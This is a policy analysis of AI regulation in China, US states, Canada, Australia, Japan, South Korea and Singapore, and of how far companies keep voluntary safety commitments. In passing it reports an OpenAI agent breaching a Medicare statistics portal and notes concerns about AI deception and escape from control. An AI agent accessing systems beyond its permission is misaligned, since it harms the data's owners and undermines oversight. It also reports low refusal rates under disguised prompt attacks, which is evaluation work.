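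Unlike Article 20, this bill specifies a party, an event and a consequence. But it belongs to the older field of vehicle regulation, so it is weak evidence that the Chinese Framework is becoming binding.

### Drafts of a general AI law

China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but its 2025 plan referred more vaguely to legislation on the healthy development of AI.

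Scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. A group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published one in 2024, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Its first article mentions promoting innovation and the AI industry first, then regulating how people develop, provide and use AI, the same three activities on which TC260 bases its roles.

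Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a rival text, the AI Model Law. Under the changes they propose for version 4.0, as summarised by AI Safety in China, developers of foundation models would have to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical steps against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would extend to agents. The scholars have outlined these changes in an article but have not released the full text.

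The two groups are drawing closer, since the university has invited many of the academy's authors to contribute. Their drafts would turn some of TC260's least enforceable advice into legal duties. But the drafts have no official standing, and according to the newsletter, it is unclear whether or when a general law will appear.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

The courts have acted before the legislature. On 7 September 2026, a week before version 3.0, the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, the Opinion on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinion is a judicial policy document, neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but lower courts are likely to follow it when they apply existing laws to AI.

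Chinese law has three main bases for liability. Ordinarily, the injured person must prove that the defendant was at fault. Under some laws, the defendant must instead prove that it was not at fault, as when a company's handling of personal information causes harm. Under no-fault liability, the defendant is liable even if it took care. In Article 3, the court applies the ordinary rule to AI, so the injured person must prove fault unless a law provides otherwise. According to Zhao, the court's reason is that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

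To decide whether someone was at fault, judges should consider:

- the setting in which people use the system;
- its degree of autonomy;
- the transparency of the technology and of information about it;
- the possible risks and how far they reach;
- the precautions that developers and providers took, and those that were technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

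Article 3 does not rank these factors or state that the duty of care rises with autonomy. A judge could well conclude that it does, since a system that acts without review needs better safeguards. But greater autonomy also leaves the user with less control, so its clearest effect may be to shift blame from the user to the provider.

The setting has a more definite effect, at least in Sun Haoliang's reading. In *规则转译* (2026), Sun, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes that high-risk uses in medicine and finance raise the provider's duty of care but do not change the basis of liability. If the hospital triage assistant misjudges a stroke, the patient must still prove fault, though a judge should expect more precautions from its provider than from the maker of a homework helper.

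Physical products come under stricter rules. Sun explains that a self-driving car falls under product liability, so judges decide whether the product was defective. They consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user had. A manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect merely by showing that it was careful. The same language model could therefore lead to two lawsuits, one about the triage company's conduct and another about the safety of a care robot.

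In driver-assistance cases, the court allows an injured person to claim against both the driver and the manufacturer if a defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm. 每经网 suggests this could end the practice of blaming the driver because the system switched itself off a second before the crash.

Warnings also protect a manufacturer less than they protect a software provider. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a buyer in Huaihua who relied on a car seller's claims about automatic emergency braking. The manual said the system could not replace the driver, but the court still held that the system fell short of what consumers could reasonably expect and posed an unreasonable danger.

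### A framework as evidence of care

Courts could consider voluntary texts under the Opinion's list of factors. A patient suing the triage company could cite version 3.0 to show that a precaution, such as controlling who may edit the medical guidance, was well known and technically possible. The company could cite the same text to show that it had taken the precautions experts recommended.

A case from the Hangzhou Internet Court suggests how judges might respond. A user asked a generative AI tool about applying to a college, received false information and sued the provider. Dai and colleagues report that the court refused to treat the tool as a product. It then checked whether the provider had reviewed illegal content strictly, warned users clearly about the tool's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy. The provider had done all three, so the user lost.

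TC260 asks for much the same precautions. But Dai and colleagues do not mention any TC260 document in their account of the judgment, and the Interim Measures already require providers to take effective steps towards accuracy. The case shows that ordinary precautions can defeat a claim, but not that following a voluntary framework can.

A framework's value as evidence will also depend on how specific it is and when it was published. A judge can check whether a company kept logs more easily than whether it followed a broad principle. If the assistant hurt someone in August 2026, a judge should not blame its provider for neglecting advice that TC260 first published in September.

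For physical products, standards carry more weight than frameworks. Under the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger or fails an applicable national or industry safety standard. A specific standard for care robots would therefore help an injured person more than the entry on embodied AI in TC260's framework.

The court's approach to open-source software comes closest to a safe harbour. Judges should weigh the type of licence, the safety measures and how much the supplier disclosed, according to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). They may excuse a supplier that gave away a code module and publicly explained its functions and security risks. A supplier that followed TC260's advice on disclosure would be better placed to use this rule. But the judge still decides, and the summary does not name any framework that guarantees protection.

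Voluntary advice may matter most for record-keeping. Sun writes that under the Opinion, a judge may accept a claim as true if the other side controls the electronic evidence and withholds it without good reason. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and process, Judge Li Jian told reporters, according to 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). Courts can also ask carmakers for records of automated and assisted driving.

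A company breaks no rule by skipping TC260's advice on records, but it may lose a case years later because it lacks the records to defend itself. Zhao therefore advises companies that their safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints could all affect their liability.

The Opinion adapts the notice rule for online platforms, so a provider that receives proper notice of defamatory output must promptly stop generating it. According to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), courts may also hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious infringement. The Opinion has no separate article on this, and judges would rely on the Civil Code.

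Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, argues that the test for fault is still not workable enough and that the limits of exemption for open and closed models are unclear. Detailed standards could help fill both gaps. For now, a company can use voluntary texts to support its case, but they do not guarantee that it will win.

There is less evidence that inspectors use these texts. The law professor Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark, and TC260 offers its ethics guideline of May 2026 as a reference for regulators, according to SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). Neither is a record of an inspector using such a text. The best-documented case of regulators relying on TC260's work is still the filing of chatbots, where they used a technical document with numerical tests.

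### Influence or common authorship

The same bodies often draft both voluntary texts and binding rules, so a binding rule does not necessarily derive from an earlier voluntary text. The CAC, for example, guided every version of the Chinese Framework and also led the labelling measures.

If the Chinese Framework caused a later rule, that rule should contain something absent from earlier law and drafts. Labelling does not meet this condition because the duty dates from January 2023. The draft labelling measures also followed version 1.0 by only five days, too little time to write them in response. The shared terms "explicit" and "implicit" more likely came from officials working on both texts at once. The chatbot tests do not meet the condition either, since they are older than version 1.0.

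AI companions are a closer case. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that people may become emotionally dependent on AI through "anthropomorphic interaction". The CAC proposed its regulation on such services three months later, in December 2025. The timing and wording are consistent with version 2.0 having influenced the regulation, but three months is a short time to prepare one, and the CAC had also guided version 2.0. TC260 made standards for these services a priority in April 2026, so that standards work followed the draft rule.

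The framework most likely had real influence on grading, because the draft standard grew out of it, although even there a committee was largely continuing its own project.

Binding law also shapes voluntary texts. The ethics guideline of May 2026 creates no new rules and builds on existing law and common industry practice, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). A researcher who later found the guideline's wording in a statute could easily mistake the guideline for the source.

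Political instructions are another common source. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. The Supreme People's Court quoted that speech when it released the Opinion. TC260's emergency guideline and the academy's Model Law cover the same functions in similar words. This shared wording is therefore poor evidence that one of these texts influenced another.

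Whether the framework causes later rules or only predicts them matters little to a Chinese company. If the officials who guide the framework also write the rules, the company can use it as a forecast either way. The difference matters more to a foreign government that hopes to copy the model, because publishing a similar document without a regulator's backing would probably achieve much less.

### What has stayed voluntary

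Not every proposal in the voluntary texts has become binding. Two years after TC260 proposed in version 1.0 of its framework that developers register powerful systems, no such general duty exists. Filing requirements still depend mainly on whether a service offered to the public could influence public opinion, and the Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

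Much of the advice on extreme risks also remains voluntary. Sheehan and Singer note that in version 2.0 TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for use if people began to lose control of an AI system. Neither this proposal nor the advice to keep weapons material out of training data has become a general binding requirement for AI developers. TC260's concerns about employment have not led to such a requirement either.

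Political priorities explain part of this pattern. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less. The chatbot tests and the labels both deal largely with content. Rules for them were also easier to write, because an inspector can check a label but has no agreed test for loss of control.

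The newsletter Geopolitechs offered another explanation in September 2025. It argued that the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules after its measures on generative AI, and was using yearly updates of the framework to keep its influence. An update is quicker to issue than a law and easier to correct.

This now looks too broad. The CAC has since issued binding rules on incident reporting and AI companions, so it has not stopped regulating. The argument holds up better for the most capable models. TC260 wrote more about self-improvement, deception and escape from human control in version 3.0, but a developer that keeps such a model in its laboratory still has no general duty to test for these risks.

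## What became of voluntary frameworks in other countries

The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Singapore all had voluntary AI frameworks by the end of 2024. None has since passed a general national AI law with penalties. South Korea passed such a law after several years of publishing ethics guidance.

| Country | Did a statute follow? | What carried over | What lawmakers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
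| United States | Only in some states | The NIST AI RMF as a yardstick; companies' safety frameworks | Colorado's risk management duty and the defence tied to NIST |
| Canada | No | Nothing | A bill with duties for high-impact systems |
| Australia | No | Nothing from the guardrails | Ten mandatory guardrails |
| Japan | Yes, in 2025, without penalties for companies | Guidelines, which now have a statute behind them | Separate duties for developers, providers and users |
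| South Korea | Yes, in force since January 2026 | Transparency, safety, human oversight and certification | Broad ethical aims such as solidarity |
| Singapore | No general one | Some advice, through sector regulators | Nothing, as there was no bill |

### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, but US agencies and procurement offices increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, according to Dhiman. Two states wrote it into safe harbours, legal provisions that fully or partly protect a company that followed a named framework.

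The Colorado General Assembly acted first with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covered high-risk AI used in important decisions, such as whom to hire. An employer that screened applicants with AI had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. It also had to assess the system's impact at least once a year.

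The second role was as a defence against the state's attorney general. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a company had to find its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and fix it. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The wording was stricter than in the test for the programme, because it joined the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and" instead of "or".

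No company appears to have used this defence in court. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined the case and argued that the act compelled discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a judge then suspended enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

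On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It does not mention NIST or any risk management framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments among the requirements removed. The employer must still tell applicants that it uses AI, explain a rejection within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The developer must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limits.

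Complying with the new act is also no defence to a breach of any other law. Colorado therefore went from rewarding good risk management to requiring companies to provide certain information, whatever their internal procedures.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to fear of overregulation, federal efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

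The surviving safe harbour is in Texas. Legislators there first considered comprehensive design requirements for high-risk private systems, then replaced them with bans on particular harmful uses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a court may not hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers in one of four ways:

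- feedback from a developer, deployer or someone else;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Suppose a manager at a Texas staffing company sets up a screening tool to reject older applicants. If the company follows NIST's profile and its own review uncovers the scheme, it has a defence. If a rejected applicant complains to the attorney general before the company knows about the scheme, following the profile helps much less, though the company still has 60 days to cure the violation. After that, a violation that cannot be cured carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

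This safe harbour is less useful than it appears. A company that finds a violation through its own testing gets the same protection without adopting any framework. The ban on discrimination also covers only intentional acts, and unequal results alone do not prove intent, so a company whose tool accidentally disadvantages older people may not have broken the law. The security publication SecureWorld still published advice to align with NIST in *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill*, on the grounds that a company should be ready to show regulators its diligence. That is sensible, but it is more a reason to keep good records than a benefit of the safe harbour.

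The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so if NIST rewrites the profile, the Texas benchmark changes without a vote in the state legislature. This keeps the law up to date, but it also lets federal officials change what a state law rewards. The White House has asked NIST to rewrite parts of its AI RMF.

### Compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers

Three other states based their laws on a different voluntary practice. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made this a legal duty for large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

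A developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests whether its models reach them and protects its model weights. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally.

The developer still chooses the thresholds. SB 53 requires it to describe how it uses national and international standards, so it could cite the NIST AI RMF without having to adopt it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a framework or to follow it. Making more commitments, and more precise ones, therefore exposes a company to greater risk of a fine. Regulators will need to watch for frameworks that become less specific each year.

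New York's RAISE Act takes effect next, on 1 January 2027, for developers above the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

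The strongest proposals did not become law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a similar bar on release, but the governor negotiated its removal before the act was finalized. A developer in any of the three states can therefore publish a framework, report that its model crossed a threshold and still release the model, provided the framework allows the release.

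The laws are also weak on harm that builds up slowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found no mechanism in SB 53 for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. A developer would therefore probably not have to report a rare mistake scattered across hundreds of hospitals.

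### The White House Accord

The United States has gone back to voluntary commitments at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

The Accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

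No court can fine a company for missing either date in this timetable. If the companies keep to it, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits. But they will hire those auditors before the minimum standards exist, so the auditors may have little to measure the companies against in the first audits.

The federal government has opposed some of the states' binding rules. Barnes & Thornburg links the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado to an executive order of December 2025, which set up a task force to litigate against state AI laws. In a statement printed with the Texas act, the governor told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress prohibits states from enforcing AI rules. If Congress overrode the state laws and left only the Accord, promises would replace binding duties. Congress had not passed such an act by early December 2026.

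### Canada and Australia

Canada published its voluntary code in September 2023 to cover the period before a planned statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, took effect. The bill would have required companies responsible for high-impact systems to assess and reduce risks, monitor the systems, keep records and report serious harm. Companies that signed the code promised similar steps for advanced generative AI, including risk assessment, testing and human monitoring.

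Canada's bill lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, and the next government did not revive it in that form. The voluntary code, meant as a stopgap, had no end date and so became the main national text on generative AI. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, found that Canada had no binding duty to assess the systemic risks of general-purpose AI and no provision, binding or voluntary, on reporting serious incidents to an authority.

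Canada's experience is weak evidence that voluntary codes prepare the way for law. The government had introduced its bill 15 months before the code, so ideas passed mainly from the bill to the code.

Australia tried to develop voluntary and mandatory rules together. On 5 September 2024 the government published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails and a proposal to make ten guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings. The first nine were nearly identical in both documents, covering accountability, risk management, data protection, testing, human control, informing users, ways to challenge decisions, transparency along the supply chain and records. For the tenth, the voluntary standard recommended that companies consult the people affected, while the proposal would have required an assessment of whether the system conformed to the guardrails.

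A company that adopted the voluntary standard would already have done most of what the proposed law required. But in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government decided not to proceed with the mandatory guardrails and to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. It thereby dropped the proposed conformity assessment and the duties for developers of general-purpose models. Two months earlier, the National AI Centre had condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption.

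Schwab and colleagues identify a 2024 online safety standard that defines a class of generative AI and has legal force, but it binds the supplier of an internet service, not the developer of a model. The decision against broader rules may not last. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal, the government began considering tougher measures, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

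### Japan and South Korea

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, a year after the first edition of the AI Guidelines for Business. The act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Companies must cooperate with government measures. If AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and give advice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for the private sector.

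The act puts businesses that develop, provide or use AI into one category instead of carrying over the guidelines' matrix of duties, and it leaves the division of labour to guidance. A hospital and the company that trained its triage model therefore have the same general duty to cooperate, and have to look in the guidelines for what each should do. The government can revise the guidelines without going back to parliament, as it did in March 2026 with version 1.2.

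Publicity could still put pressure on a well-known company, since a Japanese hospital would hesitate to buy from a supplier that the government had publicly criticised. It would have less effect on an anonymous developer abroad. Schwab and colleagues record no hard law for Japan, presumably because the act creates no enforceable duties in the areas they studied.

South Korea chose enforceable duties in its AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative or high-impact AI and to label some AI-generated content. Providers of high-impact systems, including many in healthcare, hiring and lending, need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of the steps they took. Developers of models above a set level of training compute must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Fines can reach 30 million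 won (about $20,000), but the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

The act draws partly on South Korea's national AI ethics standards of 2020, which listed ten requirements, including safety, transparency, accountability and data management. The first three became duties in the act. A voluntary certification scheme for trustworthy AI dates from 2023. The act supports such schemes and asks providers of high-impact systems to try to obtain certification, but does not require them to succeed. Aims such as solidarity and the public good stayed in the ethics standards, which suit them better because inspectors would find them hard to measure.

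South Korea seems to have taken the general aims of its law from its own guidance and much of the structure from foreign law. The list of high-impact uses resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses far more than it resembles the ethics standards, but South Korea did not copy the EU's outright bans.

### Singapore

Singapore has not passed a general AI law or tried to. Its government wants to attract AI companies and spread the technology through the economy, and it has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Singapore is also a small market that imports most of its models, so it has limited power over the companies that build them. Voluntary frameworks let officials influence those companies without giving them a reason to leave.

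Singapore relies on sector regulators for enforcement. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in November 2025. Such guidelines are not law, but the authority licenses and inspects banks, and it can consider a bank's failure to follow them when assessing the bank's risk management. In healthcare, a company must register software that counts as a medical device before selling it. A triage assistant might therefore need official approval, while a homework helper built on the same model would not.

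The gaps fall between regulators' areas of responsibility. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone builds a product on it, so nobody inspects the model itself. Personal data law applies across the economy, but it protects privacy and does not require testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

These cases fit a wider pattern. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions with economic or regulatory influence but no frontier developer of their own. The twenty include every country above except the United States, plus the EU, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

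Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched primary texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying systems, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

They found 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Of the twenty binding instruments, five defined general-purpose AI or a similar concept, and the rest imposed duties without defining it. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategies, where a mistake has less serious consequences.

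Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Binding duties usually fell on organisations that a regulator already supervised, such as internet services. Less than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to send the results to a named authority, so companies can keep most assessments internal.

The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so 22% is not a global estimate. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so it is less surprising that the EU covers them best. They counted a provision with real penalties the same as a weak one. They also excluded court rulings, defence and voluntary industry commitments, and did not examine whether anyone complies.

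### Preparation or delay

One reading of this record is that soft law prepares binding law. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's account of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. SB 53 is the best example outside China. Leading companies had already published safety frameworks by the time California legislated, so lawmakers knew that requiring them was feasible, and the companies could hardly argue otherwise. China's filing tests for chatbots likewise used an existing text.

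The opposing view is that soft law delays or replaces binding law. A government that has published a code can say it has acted, and companies can argue that a statute should wait until the code has had time to work. Canada still has no statute three years after its stopgap code, and Australia kept only the voluntary half of its plan.

There is little evidence that governments used voluntary frameworks to deliberately delay binding law. Canada already had a bill before Parliament when it issued its code, and the bill died because of an unrelated political crisis. Australia proposed binding rules on the same day as voluntary ones, which suggests it was not trying to avoid them. There is clearer evidence that governments chose voluntary frameworks instead of binding law. Australia announced that decision, Japan wrote its preference for guidance into a statute, and Singapore has only ever proposed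 guidance.

Binding laws have also been delayed. Colorado passed its act, then postponed it and later replaced it. Dhiman reports that the EU has put off its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. Even where the EU's law is in force, it relies on voluntary texts. Schwab and colleagues note that its most detailed requirements for developers of powerful models are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it.

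The mapping cannot settle the argument because it covers only one point in time. A country with ten voluntary provisions in July 2026 might be about to legislate or might have decided never to. Since the researchers recorded individual provisions and keep dated copies of their data, someone could repeat the mapping in 2028 and count how many provisions had become binding, but the count would not show whether the voluntary text caused the change.

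So far, voluntary frameworks seem to influence what a law contains more than whether a legislature passes one. They help most when they describe practices that companies already follow and officials can check, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident. Vague duties of care and bans on releasing dangerous models have fared worse. A government that intends its code to be temporary could give it an expiry date, which would force ministers to renew it publicly, replace it with a law or admit that they have no plan to do either.

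## Whether companies follow voluntary frameworks

Nobody seems to have published a study of how many companies follow TC260's framework, the NIST AI RMF or Singapore's frameworks. Researchers have instead examined AI companies' own promises and tested the models those companies released. Most of this evidence suggests partial compliance at best.

### Twelve companies' safety frameworks

Twelve AI developers have published the frameworks for managing catastrophic risk that they promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing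 the whole process.

Each document scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for not mentioning it. For full marks on risk tolerance, for instance, a company had to state the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, a second scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

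Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |

The last column shows the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 51% overall. In governance, a typical company could improve a great deal by copying its rivals. In analysis, the best provisions combined reach only 28%, which suggests that the industry has not yet worked out how to do this analysis.

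Almost none of the twelve companies described a way to discover kinds of risk they had not already thought of. All of them scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and most offered research plans instead of safeguards against loss of control.

The scores are low partly because the researchers used a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the researchers disclose this conflict of interest. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the researchers scored.

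A larger limitation is that the study scores only companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

The study also did not assess any company against a national framework, and none of the twelve companies is Chinese. Six other companies had promised frameworks in Seoul but published none, including the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). But the finding about wording applies to national texts too. If a company promises to pause development "as appropriate", nobody can show that it broke its promise. TC260's advice to test models "regularly" has the same weakness.

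### The White House commitments of 2023

A study of an earlier set of promises comes closer to measuring conduct. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

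The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed their models for every risk named in the commitments.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, with eleven scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual companies' scores average 17%.

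Companies that disclosed nothing about a commitment were marked as failing it, although they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight. This matters most for security, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. By contrast, the watermarking score of 92% was high partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

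The study doesn't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. A company that ran a red team before it signed gets the same credit as one that set one up afterwards, and Wang and colleagues did not compare signatories with companies that had refused to sign. The 53% measures only how closely public evidence matched the promises.

The rate at which companies kept the White House commitments cannot be used to estimate how many follow the NIST AI RMF. Companies signed the commitments by name, while an organisation can use or ignore NIST's framework without telling anyone. Canada's code is more comparable to the commitments because companies sign it too.

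By 2026 some companies were backing away from earlier promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The article covers an index from the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers judged them on public material. Stelling and colleagues had also found that some companies weakened their frameworks in revisions without explaining why.

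### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight, and research the safety of agents and embodied AI.

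TC260 gives much the same advice, but the commitments are a separate text. They come from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. China Daily noted that the International AI Safety Report 2026 cited the commitments alongside version 2.0 of TC260's framework. However, a company that signed the commitments did not adopt the framework by doing so.

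CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. That July, DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly disclosed what they had done. Such accounts show what a company wants to be known for, but outsiders would need test results or staff records to check them.

In the same month, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded text that added passages on international cooperation and frontier risks. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reported that CAICT planned to implement it with the signatories through disclosure and verification by testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Its absence is weak evidence of a retreat, because the second round seems to have been mainly a plan for future work.

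Chinese companies have published safety results for few of their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

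At least six of the nine developers had signed the commitments, which promised more transparency. But the count begins almost four years before anyone signed, so it can't show whether disclosure improved afterwards. The companies may also have tested in private, as chatbot providers do for official filing. The 3.6% therefore measures disclosure and is probably a poor guide to how much testing companies do.

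### Tests of Chinese models

CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models measure the safeguards more directly. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and all three companies had signed the commitments. CAICT released its ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November. AI Safety in China reports that the models refused less than 40% of the time under advanced prompt attacks, in which a user disguises a harmful request.

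A company could score badly on CAICT's tests without breaking its commitments, because it had promised to test its models but not that they would pass. CAICT also has no comparable results from before the commitments, so its tests show how weak the safeguards were in 2025 but not whether the commitments had strengthened them.

CAICT ran the tests itself, and the published summaries name no outside funder. It also collects companies' reports on the commitments and relies on the industry alliance to bring companies into its testing programme. These ties give it access to the companies, and perhaps also a reason to be tactful about them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so a bank choosing a model often can't tell which ones did badly.

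For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July. It would then issue certificates and publish results. Named results would be more useful to buyers than anonymous ones. But a company that expects to fail can choose not to register, so the average result in a voluntary round will probably be better than the average across the industry.

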